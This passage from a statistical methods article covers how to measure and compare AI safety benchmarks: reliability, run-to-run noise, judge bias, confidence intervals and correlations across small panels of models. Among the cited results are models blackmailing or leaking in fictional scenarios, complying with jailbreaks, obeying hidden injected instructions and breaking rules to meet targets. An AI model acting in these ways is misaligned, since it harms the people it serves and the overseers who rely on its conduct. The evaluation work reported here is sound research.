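| 200 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 30% |

With ten models, increasing the number of items from 200 to 1,000 raises power by about one percentage point. Testing 20 models on 200 items each raises power to about 60% and requires less than half as many answers.

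Adding questions to real benchmarks also brings diminishing returns. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that every benchmark improved with more questions up to about 1,000, but some gained little after that. Quality mattered too, since a 300-question sample of the science test ARC-Easy gave steadier scores than a 30,000-question benchmark built with the help of language models.

### Noise in a real panel

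Wang and colleagues calculated standard errors for five of their tests. For each test, the table compares the largest standard error for any model with the standard deviation between models, both in percentage points. Reliability here is 1 − (standard error/standard deviation)².

| Test | Items | Largest standard error | Standard deviation between models | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 500 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 0.94 |
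| GPQA | 198 | 3.6 | 18.2 | 0.96 |
| R-Judge, headline score | up to 571 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 0.96 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 100 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 0.96 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | about 150 | 3.7 | 28.5 | 0.98 |

The worst-case standard errors were 13% to 25% of the spread between models, so reliability was about 0.94 or higher, counting only item noise. Most models had smaller errors. The calculation also treats differences in item difficulty as noise, although a hard set of items lowers every model's score and mostly doesn't affect the comparison between models.

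More prompts would therefore have improved the correlation estimates very little. If both scores have a reliability of 0.94, measurement error reduces a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.47. With ten models, the confidence interval around 0.47 has a half-width of 0.54, compared with 0.52 if the scores were measured perfectly. Adding five models would reduce the half-width from 0.54 to 0.42.

Reliability depends on which models are compared as well as on the test. The standard deviations above come from a panel of about 40 models. The reported GPQA scores of the ten models in the InjecAgent example had a standard deviation of only 10.2 points, so a standard error of 3.6 points gives a reliability of 0.88.

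Another way to estimate reliability is to split the items at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the results. Because each half is shorter than the full test, researchers then apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test K times as long:

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

AgentHarm has only 44 tasks, but scores on its two halves correlated at 0.93, which gives an estimated reliability of 2 × 0.93/1.93 = 0.96 for the full test. The other tests with many items were at least as reliable.

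### Rare failures and ceilings

Testing each model on more prompts helps a lot when the true scores are close together. Suppose the models' true failure rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.44 points and reliability is 0.56, so a true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured capability score shrinks to an expected 0.45. With 5,000 prompts, reliability rises to 0.93 and the expected correlation to 0.58.

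Scores near a ceiling cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues also ran XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Every model refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, and the standard deviation between models was 4.5 points. A standard error of 3 points would give a reliability of 0.56 for these refusal rates, but 0.99 for the jailbreak test in the table. Using harder prompts often helps more than adding easy ones, because harder prompts spread the models' scores out.

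### Noise that more items do not remove

Adding items averages out errors that vary from item to item, but not an error that affects all of a model's answers in the same way.

Testing models on only a few scenarios can cause such errors. In Wang and colleagues' test of blackmail and leaks, 100 decisions per model gave an apparent reliability of 0.96. But the decisions came from just two kinds of scenario, and models' scores on the two correlated at 0.54, which implies a reliability of 0.70 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Adding more decisions in the same scenarios would not help much, but using about eight scenarios of this kind would raise reliability to 0.9.

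Scores also change from run to run, especially for agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use graded by an AI judge. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, single runs this noisy would have a reliability of 0.77, and averages of four runs would have a reliability of 0.93. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores on software repair could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

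Published stability figures can be too optimistic. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safety score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while a score from nine runs differed by only 0.9 points. The second gap is small partly because the ten-run average includes those same nine runs. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average would typically differ by about 2.8 points from the average over unlimited runs.

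Repeated runs are less useful when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed a typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to find out whether more are worthwhile.

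### Judges and prompt formats

An AI judge that is too strict with every model changes the measured failure rates but not the correlation, while a judge that favours some models over others changes both.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines error in the average safety rating. Three AI judges rated 141 responses from four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, while the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

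Favouritism towards particular models is the subject of Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Nine AI judges rated answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability can rise no higher than

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

This ceiling was 0.60 for questions from MT-Bench, a test of answer quality. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured second score would appear as 0.46, no matter how many questions the study used. One of the nine judges was deliberately weak. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to just under 0.80 for MT-Bench and to between 0.83 and 0.93 for the other three sets of questions.

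Anand found that having judges pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a rating, raised the ceiling to 0.99. But the judges favored the answer that came first by 8.6 percentage points, so a study should present each pair in both orders.

Graders can agree more closely on clear-cut safety outcomes. When Wang and colleagues regraded the blackmail and jailbreak tests with a different AI grader, the models' new scores correlated with the originals at 0.97 and 0.98. A similar check of refusals on AgentHarm gave a correlation of only 0.69. Regrading saved answers takes little compute because the models don't have to run again.

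The way a study poses its questions can matter more than the number of repeats. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight. There were five instruments, or question formats, and each was repeated five times. Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. It measured whether each model's profile, meaning its relative preferences across the 15 outcomes, stayed the same with other instruments. Hung estimated these reliabilities:

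| Instruments | Repeats | Reliability of a model's profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| about 38 | 5 | 0.80 |

With five instruments, reliability would not exceed about 0.42 even with unlimited repeats. These figures describe profiles, so they don't apply directly to a correlation across models. Hung also analysed each outcome separately, which is closer to what a panel study needs. Reliability was 0.89 for preferences about human oversight but 0.31 for shutdown. For four outcomes, Hung detected no stable differences between models.

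However, averaging over formats can hide real differences. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on ARC-Easy with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed by 16.6 points with two. They recommend averaging over details that the reported result would not mention, such as the exact wording, and reporting results separately for each setting that it would name, such as the number of examples.

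### Correcting a correlation for noise

If both reliabilities are known, dividing by the attenuation factor removes the bias:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.48 to 0.60. The ends of the interval need the same correction. For ten models, the interval from −0.21 to 0.85 becomes −0.27 to 1.07, which is wider and extends past 1, the largest possible correlation.

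In practice, researchers have to estimate the reliabilities, which adds error to the correction. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard individual training images are for an AI model to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or even negative, and the standard correction produced values beyond ±1 in 70 of the 100 classes. Li and Ni also proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite, even if researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs.

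Their alternative is to test whether each reliability is above zero. If either fails, researchers report the uncorrected correlation and say that they chose not to correct it. If both pass, they divide by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities, which gives a smaller correction.

For ten models with three repeated measurements each, an estimated reliability must exceed about 0.49 to pass at Li and Ni's 10% significance level. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 have upper bounds of 0.96 and 0.87, so the rule raises the observed correlation of 0.48 only to 0.53. In simulations with 20 units (here, models) and true reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 94% of the time. With 500 units, it more than halved the average squared error.

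Researchers should also leave the correlation uncorrected if the errors in the two scores may be related, which could happen if one judge grades both tests or if formatting mistakes lower both scores. Shared errors can inflate a correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities would inflate it further. The reliability must also account for the relevant sources of noise. For example, a split-half reliability of 0.96 does not measure disagreement between judges. If both reliabilities are above 0.9, the correction is usually too small to matter in a panel of ten.

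### Intervals for one model's failure rate

For a fixed-panel claim such as "model A fails less often than model B", the number of items determines the precision. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate p on N items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This approximation is poor when there are few items or few failures.

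*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items for models with known accuracy. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. If a model passes or fails every item, the interval has zero width.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

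(p + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For 100 items:

| Failures | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

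When a model has no failures on N prompts, the useful figure is the upper limit on its failure rate, which is roughly 3/N at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures on 520 prompts puts the failure rate below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

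The right interval also depends on what the score represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them. This is the previous section's choice between fixed and sampled items, applied to a single model.

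Suppose a model takes a 100-question benchmark five times. It always answers 60 questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its expected score is 70%. Three calculations give different margins of error:

| Calculation | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy: only run-to-run variation counts | ±2 |
| All 500 answers treated as independent | ±4 |
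| Generalized accuracy: the choice of questions also counts | ±8 |

The middle calculation is wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming data, where pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. To predict behaviour on new prompts, a study needs the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider. The researchers also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

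### Clustered items

Many safety benchmarks contain several versions of the same prompt, which together provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

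The correction is similar to the one for related models, but uses a single ICC. With v versions of each template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (v − 1) × ICC. Qiu estimated an ICC of 0.74, so with 10 versions the factor was 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7, and the 100 problems were equivalent to about 13 unrelated ones. Multiplying the width of the intervals by √7.7 ≈ 2.8 restored coverage to roughly 95%.

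The ICC varies greatly between benchmarks, and its median was only 0.03 for software repair tasks from the same code repository. A team can estimate the ICC from earlier results on the same benchmark. Resampling whole templates is a less dependable remedy when there are few of them. In Qiu's data, it gave 85% coverage with ten templates.

### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise, because both models tend to fail the same items. Suppose model A fails 50 of 500 prompts and model B fails 35. The difference is 3.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.5 if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated.

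Now suppose that 25 prompts defeated both models, so A alone failed 25 and B alone failed 10. The standard error of the difference depends on the 35 prompts where the results differ:

standard error = √(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/500)/500 = 1.2 percentage points

The interval narrows to between 0.7 and 5.3, which excludes zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals for paired differences also fail on small benchmarks. An exact test avoids the problem by calculating the probability that 35 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.02.

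Rare failures require far more prompts. For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂ that answer separate sets of prompts, 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level requires

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per model. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a study needs about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 for a two-sided test. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 23% power to detect that change, and HarmBench, with 400, has 19%. None of the eight suites that Kaur examined reached 80%. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes only about 430 prompts per model, which half of them had.

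Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails on, about 1,350 prompts are enough for an exact one-sided test.

Comparing every pair in a panel of ten models further increases the number of prompts needed. About two of the 45 pairs would differ significantly by chance at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally safe. A simple safeguard is to divide that 5% by 45. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between any two models would then take about 10,000 prompts per model in a two-sided, unpaired test.

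## Comparing two safety metrics on the same models

Safety papers often claim that one safety metric correlates more strongly with capability than another. Ren and colleagues' safetywashing study makes many such comparisons when it sorts safety benchmarks by their correlation with capability. Each comparison relies on the difference between two correlations, and the confidence interval for that difference is usually wider than the interval for either correlation.

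### Why two significance tests do not settle it

Suppose that ten models take a capability test and two safety tests, A and B. Metric A correlates with capability at 0.7, metric B correlates with capability at 0.2, and A and B correlate with each other at 0.3. The first correlation is significant (p = 0.024) and the second is not (p = 0.58), but this does not establish that A is more strongly related to capability than B is.

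The two tests don't support this conclusion, because each compares one correlation with zero, not with the other correlation. The 95% interval for B's correlation runs from −0.49 to 0.74, which includes 0.7. With ten models, a correlation of 0.64 is significant and one of 0.62 is not, although the difference between them is negligible.

García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, describes a psychology study in which researchers correlated the programming grades of 73 students with the relative length of two fingers on each hand. They reported a significant correlation for the right hand (−0.22) and a non-significant one for the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.46, so the study had no evidence that the two correlations differ.

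### An interval for the difference

The correlations of A and B with capability are dependent, meaning their errors are related, because they come from the same ten models and the same capability scores. For example, a very capable model that does unusually well on both safety tests raises both correlations. When these errors tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel in the difference between the correlations, so a method that assumes independent correlations gives too wide a confidence interval for that difference.

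Zou's method, from *Toward using confidence intervals to compare correlations* (2007), takes this into account. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two metrics' correlations with capability, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, and l and u the lower and upper ends of each correlation's Fisher interval. The interval for the difference is

lower end = r₁ − r₂ − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)² − 2c(r₁ − l₁)(u₂ − r₂))

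upper end = r₁ − r₂ + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)² − 2c(u₁ − r₁)(r₂ − l₂))

where c estimates how strongly r₁ and r₂ would vary together over repeated panels:

c = ((r₁₂ − ½r₁r₂)(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²) + r₁₂³) / ((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The lower end covers the case where the true r₁ is below its estimate and the true r₂ is above. The upper end covers the reverse. For metrics A and B the calculation runs as follows:

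1. Find the two Fisher intervals. For 0.7 it is 0.126 to 0.923, and for 0.2 it is −0.492 to 0.737.
2. Calculate c: (0.23 × 0.38 + 0.027)/(0.51 × 0.96) = 0.234.
3. For the lower end, the distances are 0.7 − 0.126 = 0.574 and 0.737 − 0.2 = 0.537. The square root is √(0.330 + 0.288 − 0.144) = 0.688, and 0.5 − 0.688 = −0.19.
4. For the upper end, the distances are 0.923 − 0.7 = 0.223 and 0.2 + 0.492 = 0.692. The square root is √(0.050 + 0.478 − 0.072) = 0.675, and 0.5 + 0.675 = 1.18.

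The difference of 0.5 therefore has an interval from −0.19 to 1.18. (A difference between two correlations can be as large as 2.) Metric A may correlate with capability much more strongly than metric B does, or slightly less strongly.

With these correlations, the interval would exclude zero with 17 or more models. If the three correlations are the true ones, a study of ten models would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, and reaching 80% power would require roughly 33 models.

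The correlation between the two safety metrics matters a great deal:

| Correlation between the metrics | Interval for the difference of 0.5, ten models |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 to 1.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.19 to 1.18 |
| 0.6 | −0.02 to 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 to 1.07 |

García-Pérez notes that papers rarely report this number. Without it, readers can't check the comparison. A study should publish each model's scores, or at least all three correlations.

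Two benchmarks can both correlate strongly with an outcome and still be hard to rank when only ten models are tested. *One Capability or Many?* reports a ten-model comparison of how well occupation-specific and general benchmarks predict results on GDPval, a test of professional work. The occupation-specific benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. But suppose one benchmark correlates with GDPval at 0.9 and another at 0.7, and the two correlate with each other at 0.7. With ten models, the confidence interval for the difference of 0.2 runs from −0.08 to 0.75, which includes zero.

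García-Pérez tested ten methods for comparing dependent correlations in simulations with 20 to 200 observations. Five kept their false positive rate near 5% on normal data, including Zou's interval, although it was the least accurate of the five when samples were small and the two metrics were highly correlated. García-Pérez prefers Williams' test, which gives a p-value of about 0.17 for metrics A and B. All five methods became unreliable on some kinds of non-normal data. No simulation had as few as ten observations, so a borderline result from ten models deserves little weight. The free program *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) calculates both Zou's interval and Williams' test, and also handles correlations from separate panels.

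### Two scores from one benchmark

The choice of metric can matter even within one benchmark. Researchers can score R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe agent sessions, by specificity or balanced accuracy, among other metrics. Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that a model recognises as harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe sessions the model catches. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with specificity.

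Across 18 of these models, published scores on the two metrics have a rank correlation of 0.70. Zou's method, with Bonett-Wright intervals for the individual correlations, then gives a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.92 for the difference of 0.55 between the metrics' correlations with MMLU. With GPQA in place of MMLU, the difference is 0.42 and its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.75. This is fairly good evidence that balanced accuracy correlates more strongly with knowledge than specificity does, although both intervals are calculated as if related models were independent.

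R-Judge's official score, F1, correlates with MMLU at 0.76. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. Whether R-Judge follows capability therefore depends on which score is used.

### Partial correlation

A related question is whether two safety metrics share anything besides capability. If more capable models do better on both, the metrics will correlate even if they otherwise have nothing in common. Partial correlation measures the association that remains after accounting for capability:

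partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂)/√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The product r₁r₂ is the correlation that capability alone would produce between the two metrics. For metrics A and B it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.14)/0.70 = 0.23.

Adjusting for capability reduces the effective sample size by one, so the standard error on Fisher's scale becomes 1/√(n − 4). With ten models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.23 runs from −0.51 to 0.78. Each additional variable reduces the effective sample size by one more. Adjusting for four variables with ten models would give a standard error of 1/√3, about 50% larger than with no adjustment.

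A bigger problem is that no capability score fully measures capability. If two safety metrics each correlate with true capability at 0.8 and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. Controlling for true capability would give a partial correlation of zero. Controlling for a score that correlates with true capability at only 0.8 gives an expected partial correlation of 0.39, and even a score that correlates at 0.95 gives 0.15. Testing more models would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

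Wang and colleagues' capability score averages MMLU and GPQA, so it measures knowledge but not planning or tool use, which their agent benchmarks require. Any association that remains after adjusting for this score could still come from differences in those skills.

### Capability, task success and misalignment

Wang and colleagues directly tested one difference between dependent correlations. Across 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench, and at −0.41 with avoiding misaligned behaviour (blackmail and leaks) in fictional scenarios. The difference was −1.00, with a bootstrap interval from −1.48 to −0.49.

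The result held in several checks. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from −1.49 to −0.59, and leaving out one developer at a time gave differences between −0.90 and −1.16. The interval from Zou's method also excludes zero, even with c set to −1, its least favourable value. The difference was negative in every random subset of ten models that Wang and colleagues drew, but those subsets overlapped, so they varied less than new panels of ten would.

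The contrast shows that capability is related to the two outcomes in opposite directions. It does not show that capability is more strongly related to one than the other, because the strengths of the two correlations, 0.60 and 0.41, differ by only 0.19. García-Pérez recommends reversing the sign of one metric before comparing strengths. If the two outcomes are unrelated to each other, the confidence interval for the 0.19 difference runs from about −0.37 to 0.74.

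The contrast also applies only to this panel. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding misaligned behaviour was much weaker, at −0.16. They did not measure task success for the new models, so they could not test the contrast again.

They also tested whether R-Judge scores follow misalignment avoidance more closely than task success. The difference was 0.50, but its interval, from −0.07 to 1.14, includes zero, so the question remains open. The answer may also depend on which R-Judge metric is used. After adjusting for capability, misalignment avoidance correlated at 0.37 with specificity but at only 0.04 with balanced accuracy.

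### Two tests of harmful compliance

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found the strongest association between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, in which each model received 50 forbidden requests under three published templates. To make the adjustment, they ranked the models on capability and on both safety tests, used capability rank to predict each safety rank, and correlated the prediction errors.

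The correlation of 0.72 from the section on choosing models has a developer-level interval from 0.17 to 0.97. If the 19 models were unrelated, the formula would give a narrower interval, from about 0.33 to 0.90. The permutation p-value of 0.0005 was the smallest of nine tests, and it stays below 0.01 when multiplied by nine to correct for the number of tests.

Because failed attempts count as safe on AgentHarm, weak tool skills could explain part of the correlation. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the AgentHarm score with the share of harmful tasks each model refused. The partial correlation was still 0.67. That makes weak tool skills an unlikely explanation, although the developer-level interval can include zero under some assumptions about the two models without AgentHarm scores.

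Both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so their results should agree if both work. That agreement does not show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and its partial correlation with misalignment avoidance was only 0.13. The difference between the two partial correlations was 0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.10 when Wang and colleagues resampled models and from 0.00 to 1.10 when they resampled developers. AgentHarm therefore probably correlates more strongly with jailbreak resistance than with misalignment avoidance, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.72 and 0.13 suggests.

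### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked the same kind of question on a much larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and gave each benchmark a label such as "reasoning", "refusal" or "bias". They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They then calculated rank correlations between every pair of the remaining 48 and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole model families.

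If the labels are meaningful, benchmarks that share one should correlate more strongly than benchmarks that don't. Among the capability benchmarks, however, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. Safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. Desai and colleagues point out that these low correlations don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

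The researchers predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a label and whether both or neither used an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.53 for a matching scoring method and −0.06 for a shared label. Two safety metrics can therefore agree partly because an AI judge scores both.

The study also compared dependent correlations directly. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, such as whether Maria or John is strong. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias. It doesn't establish that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, because Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which could raise scores on both BBQ and reasoning tests.

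To check whether older models were responsible for the findings, they split the panel into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released since. Eight of the nine main results held in both halves. The BBQ difference was 0.12 in the older half and 0.18 in the newer one. The ninth result kept its direction, but its interval included zero in the smaller samples. The two halves contain different models, so this is a real replication, though many models come from the same developers.

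### Agreement among twelve models

Li and colleagues compared four agent-safety benchmarks on twelve models from 2025 and 2026. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the 11 models with complete results, they reported a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). Recalculating W from their published scores, with average ranks for ties and the usual correction, gives about 0.19 (p of about 0.67), which is also not evidence that the benchmarks agree.

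InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, provided almost no ranking because ten of the 11 models resisted every attack and the other failed in about one of every 50 cases. The sample of models was also too small to show that the benchmarks are independent. With 12 models, an observed correlation of zero between two benchmarks has a confidence interval from about −0.57 to 0.57. The strongest association was a negative one between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. That association had a p-value of 0.016, which was not significant after a correction for six comparisons.

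It is much better established that the two benchmarks rank some individual models differently. Grok 4.20 completed 74% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 4%. The order reversed on AgentDojo, where hidden instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and 40% of the time against Grok 4.20. The two models' confidence intervals are far apart on both tests, so someone choosing the safer model would pick a different one depending on the benchmark. Two models are enough to show this reversal, but a general claim about how the benchmarks relate across models needs many more.

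### Why a large correlation matrix does not add models

If ten models take the same fifteen benchmarks, the benchmarks form 105 pairs, but all 105 correlations come from the same ten models. Treating these correlations as independent would be the same kind of error that Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe in medical research in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. If researchers measure ten patients before and after treatment and pool the results into 20 data points, the correlation needed for significance falls from 0.63 to 0.44, although they still have only ten patients.

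Averaging the correlations in a matrix gives a somewhat more precise estimate than a single correlation does. If 15 benchmarks all have true correlations of 0.73 with one another and we run every model on all of them, the standard error of the average correlation is about 63% of the standard error of a single one. We would get the same improvement from about 2.5 times as many models. If the 105 correlations were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 10% of that of a single correlation. Averaging does not make the individual correlations more precise.

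Epoch AI publishes a matrix of this kind, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. (Its description gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.) It includes only benchmarks that share at least five models with every other benchmark in it. If a pair shares exactly five models and has a correlation of 0.73, the formula gives an interval from −0.56 to 0.99. The formula is unreliable for so few models, but five models clearly provide very little information about that pair's correlation.

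Different cells of the matrix can also be calculated on different models, so a difference between two cells may reflect the models rather than the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations. Its results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but its results for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024. Almost any benchmark would rank GPT-2 XL and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same order. Before comparing two cells, a reader should recalculate both on the models with scores on all the benchmarks involved. That can shrink the panel sharply. In *One Capability or Many?*, only 96 of 421 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

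## Why correlations from small panels shrink or reverse as models are added

Reported correlations from small panels tend to shrink as models are added because authors and readers notice large correlations, and in a small panel a correlation is often large by luck. That luck has no effect on the models added later. Without this selection, a correlation from ten randomly chosen models is about as likely to rise as to fall when the panel grows. A correlation can also change because the new models really differ from the original ones, and a study needs to tell these two causes apart.

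### The significance filter

Suppose the true correlation between capability and a safety metric is 0.3, and many teams each test ten models. Only about 13% of them will get a significant result, because that requires an observed correlation of at least 0.632 in size, more than twice the true value. About 2% of the significant correlations will be negative, which is the wrong direction. If journals publish only the significant results, every published correlation will overstate the size of the true one, even though every team calculated correctly.

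Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named these two problems. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size, measured by the exaggeration ratio: the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. For a positive true correlation ρ, the share of significant results with the wrong sign is

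Φ(−1.96 − √(n − 3) × artanh(ρ)) / power

For ten models and a true correlation of 0.3, this is 0.0027/0.130, or about 2%. The same normal approximation gives the other figures in the table:

| True correlation | Power with 10 models | Average size when significant | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.71 | 7 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 0.72 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
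| 0.7 | 63% | 0.78 | 1.1 | almost none |

The average significant correlation is between 0.71 and 0.78 in every row, so readers can infer very little about the size of the true correlation from the size of a significant correlation across ten models.

Gelman and Carlin found that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it is below 10%. With ten models, power is 50% when the true correlation is about 0.63 and 10% when it is about 0.25.

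Their main example is a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-percentage-point difference was significant (p = 0.015). But earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

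Unlike the "observed power" that Hoenig and Heisey criticised, this calculation is legitimate after a study because the assumed effect comes from outside evidence, but it is only as good as that evidence. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that other tools are usually better. One is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would reach significance (a correlation of 0.632 for ten models), which requires no guess about the true effect. Another is to test against the smallest effect that matters instead of zero. To reject all correlations of 0.3 or less in a one-sided test at the 5% level, a ten-model study would need to observe a correlation of at least 0.73.

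Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not normally use these tools himself because they depend on statistical significance, which he considers a bad way to summarise data. They are still useful to readers of published studies, since the results that get attention are often selected for significance.

### Two early findings that did not last

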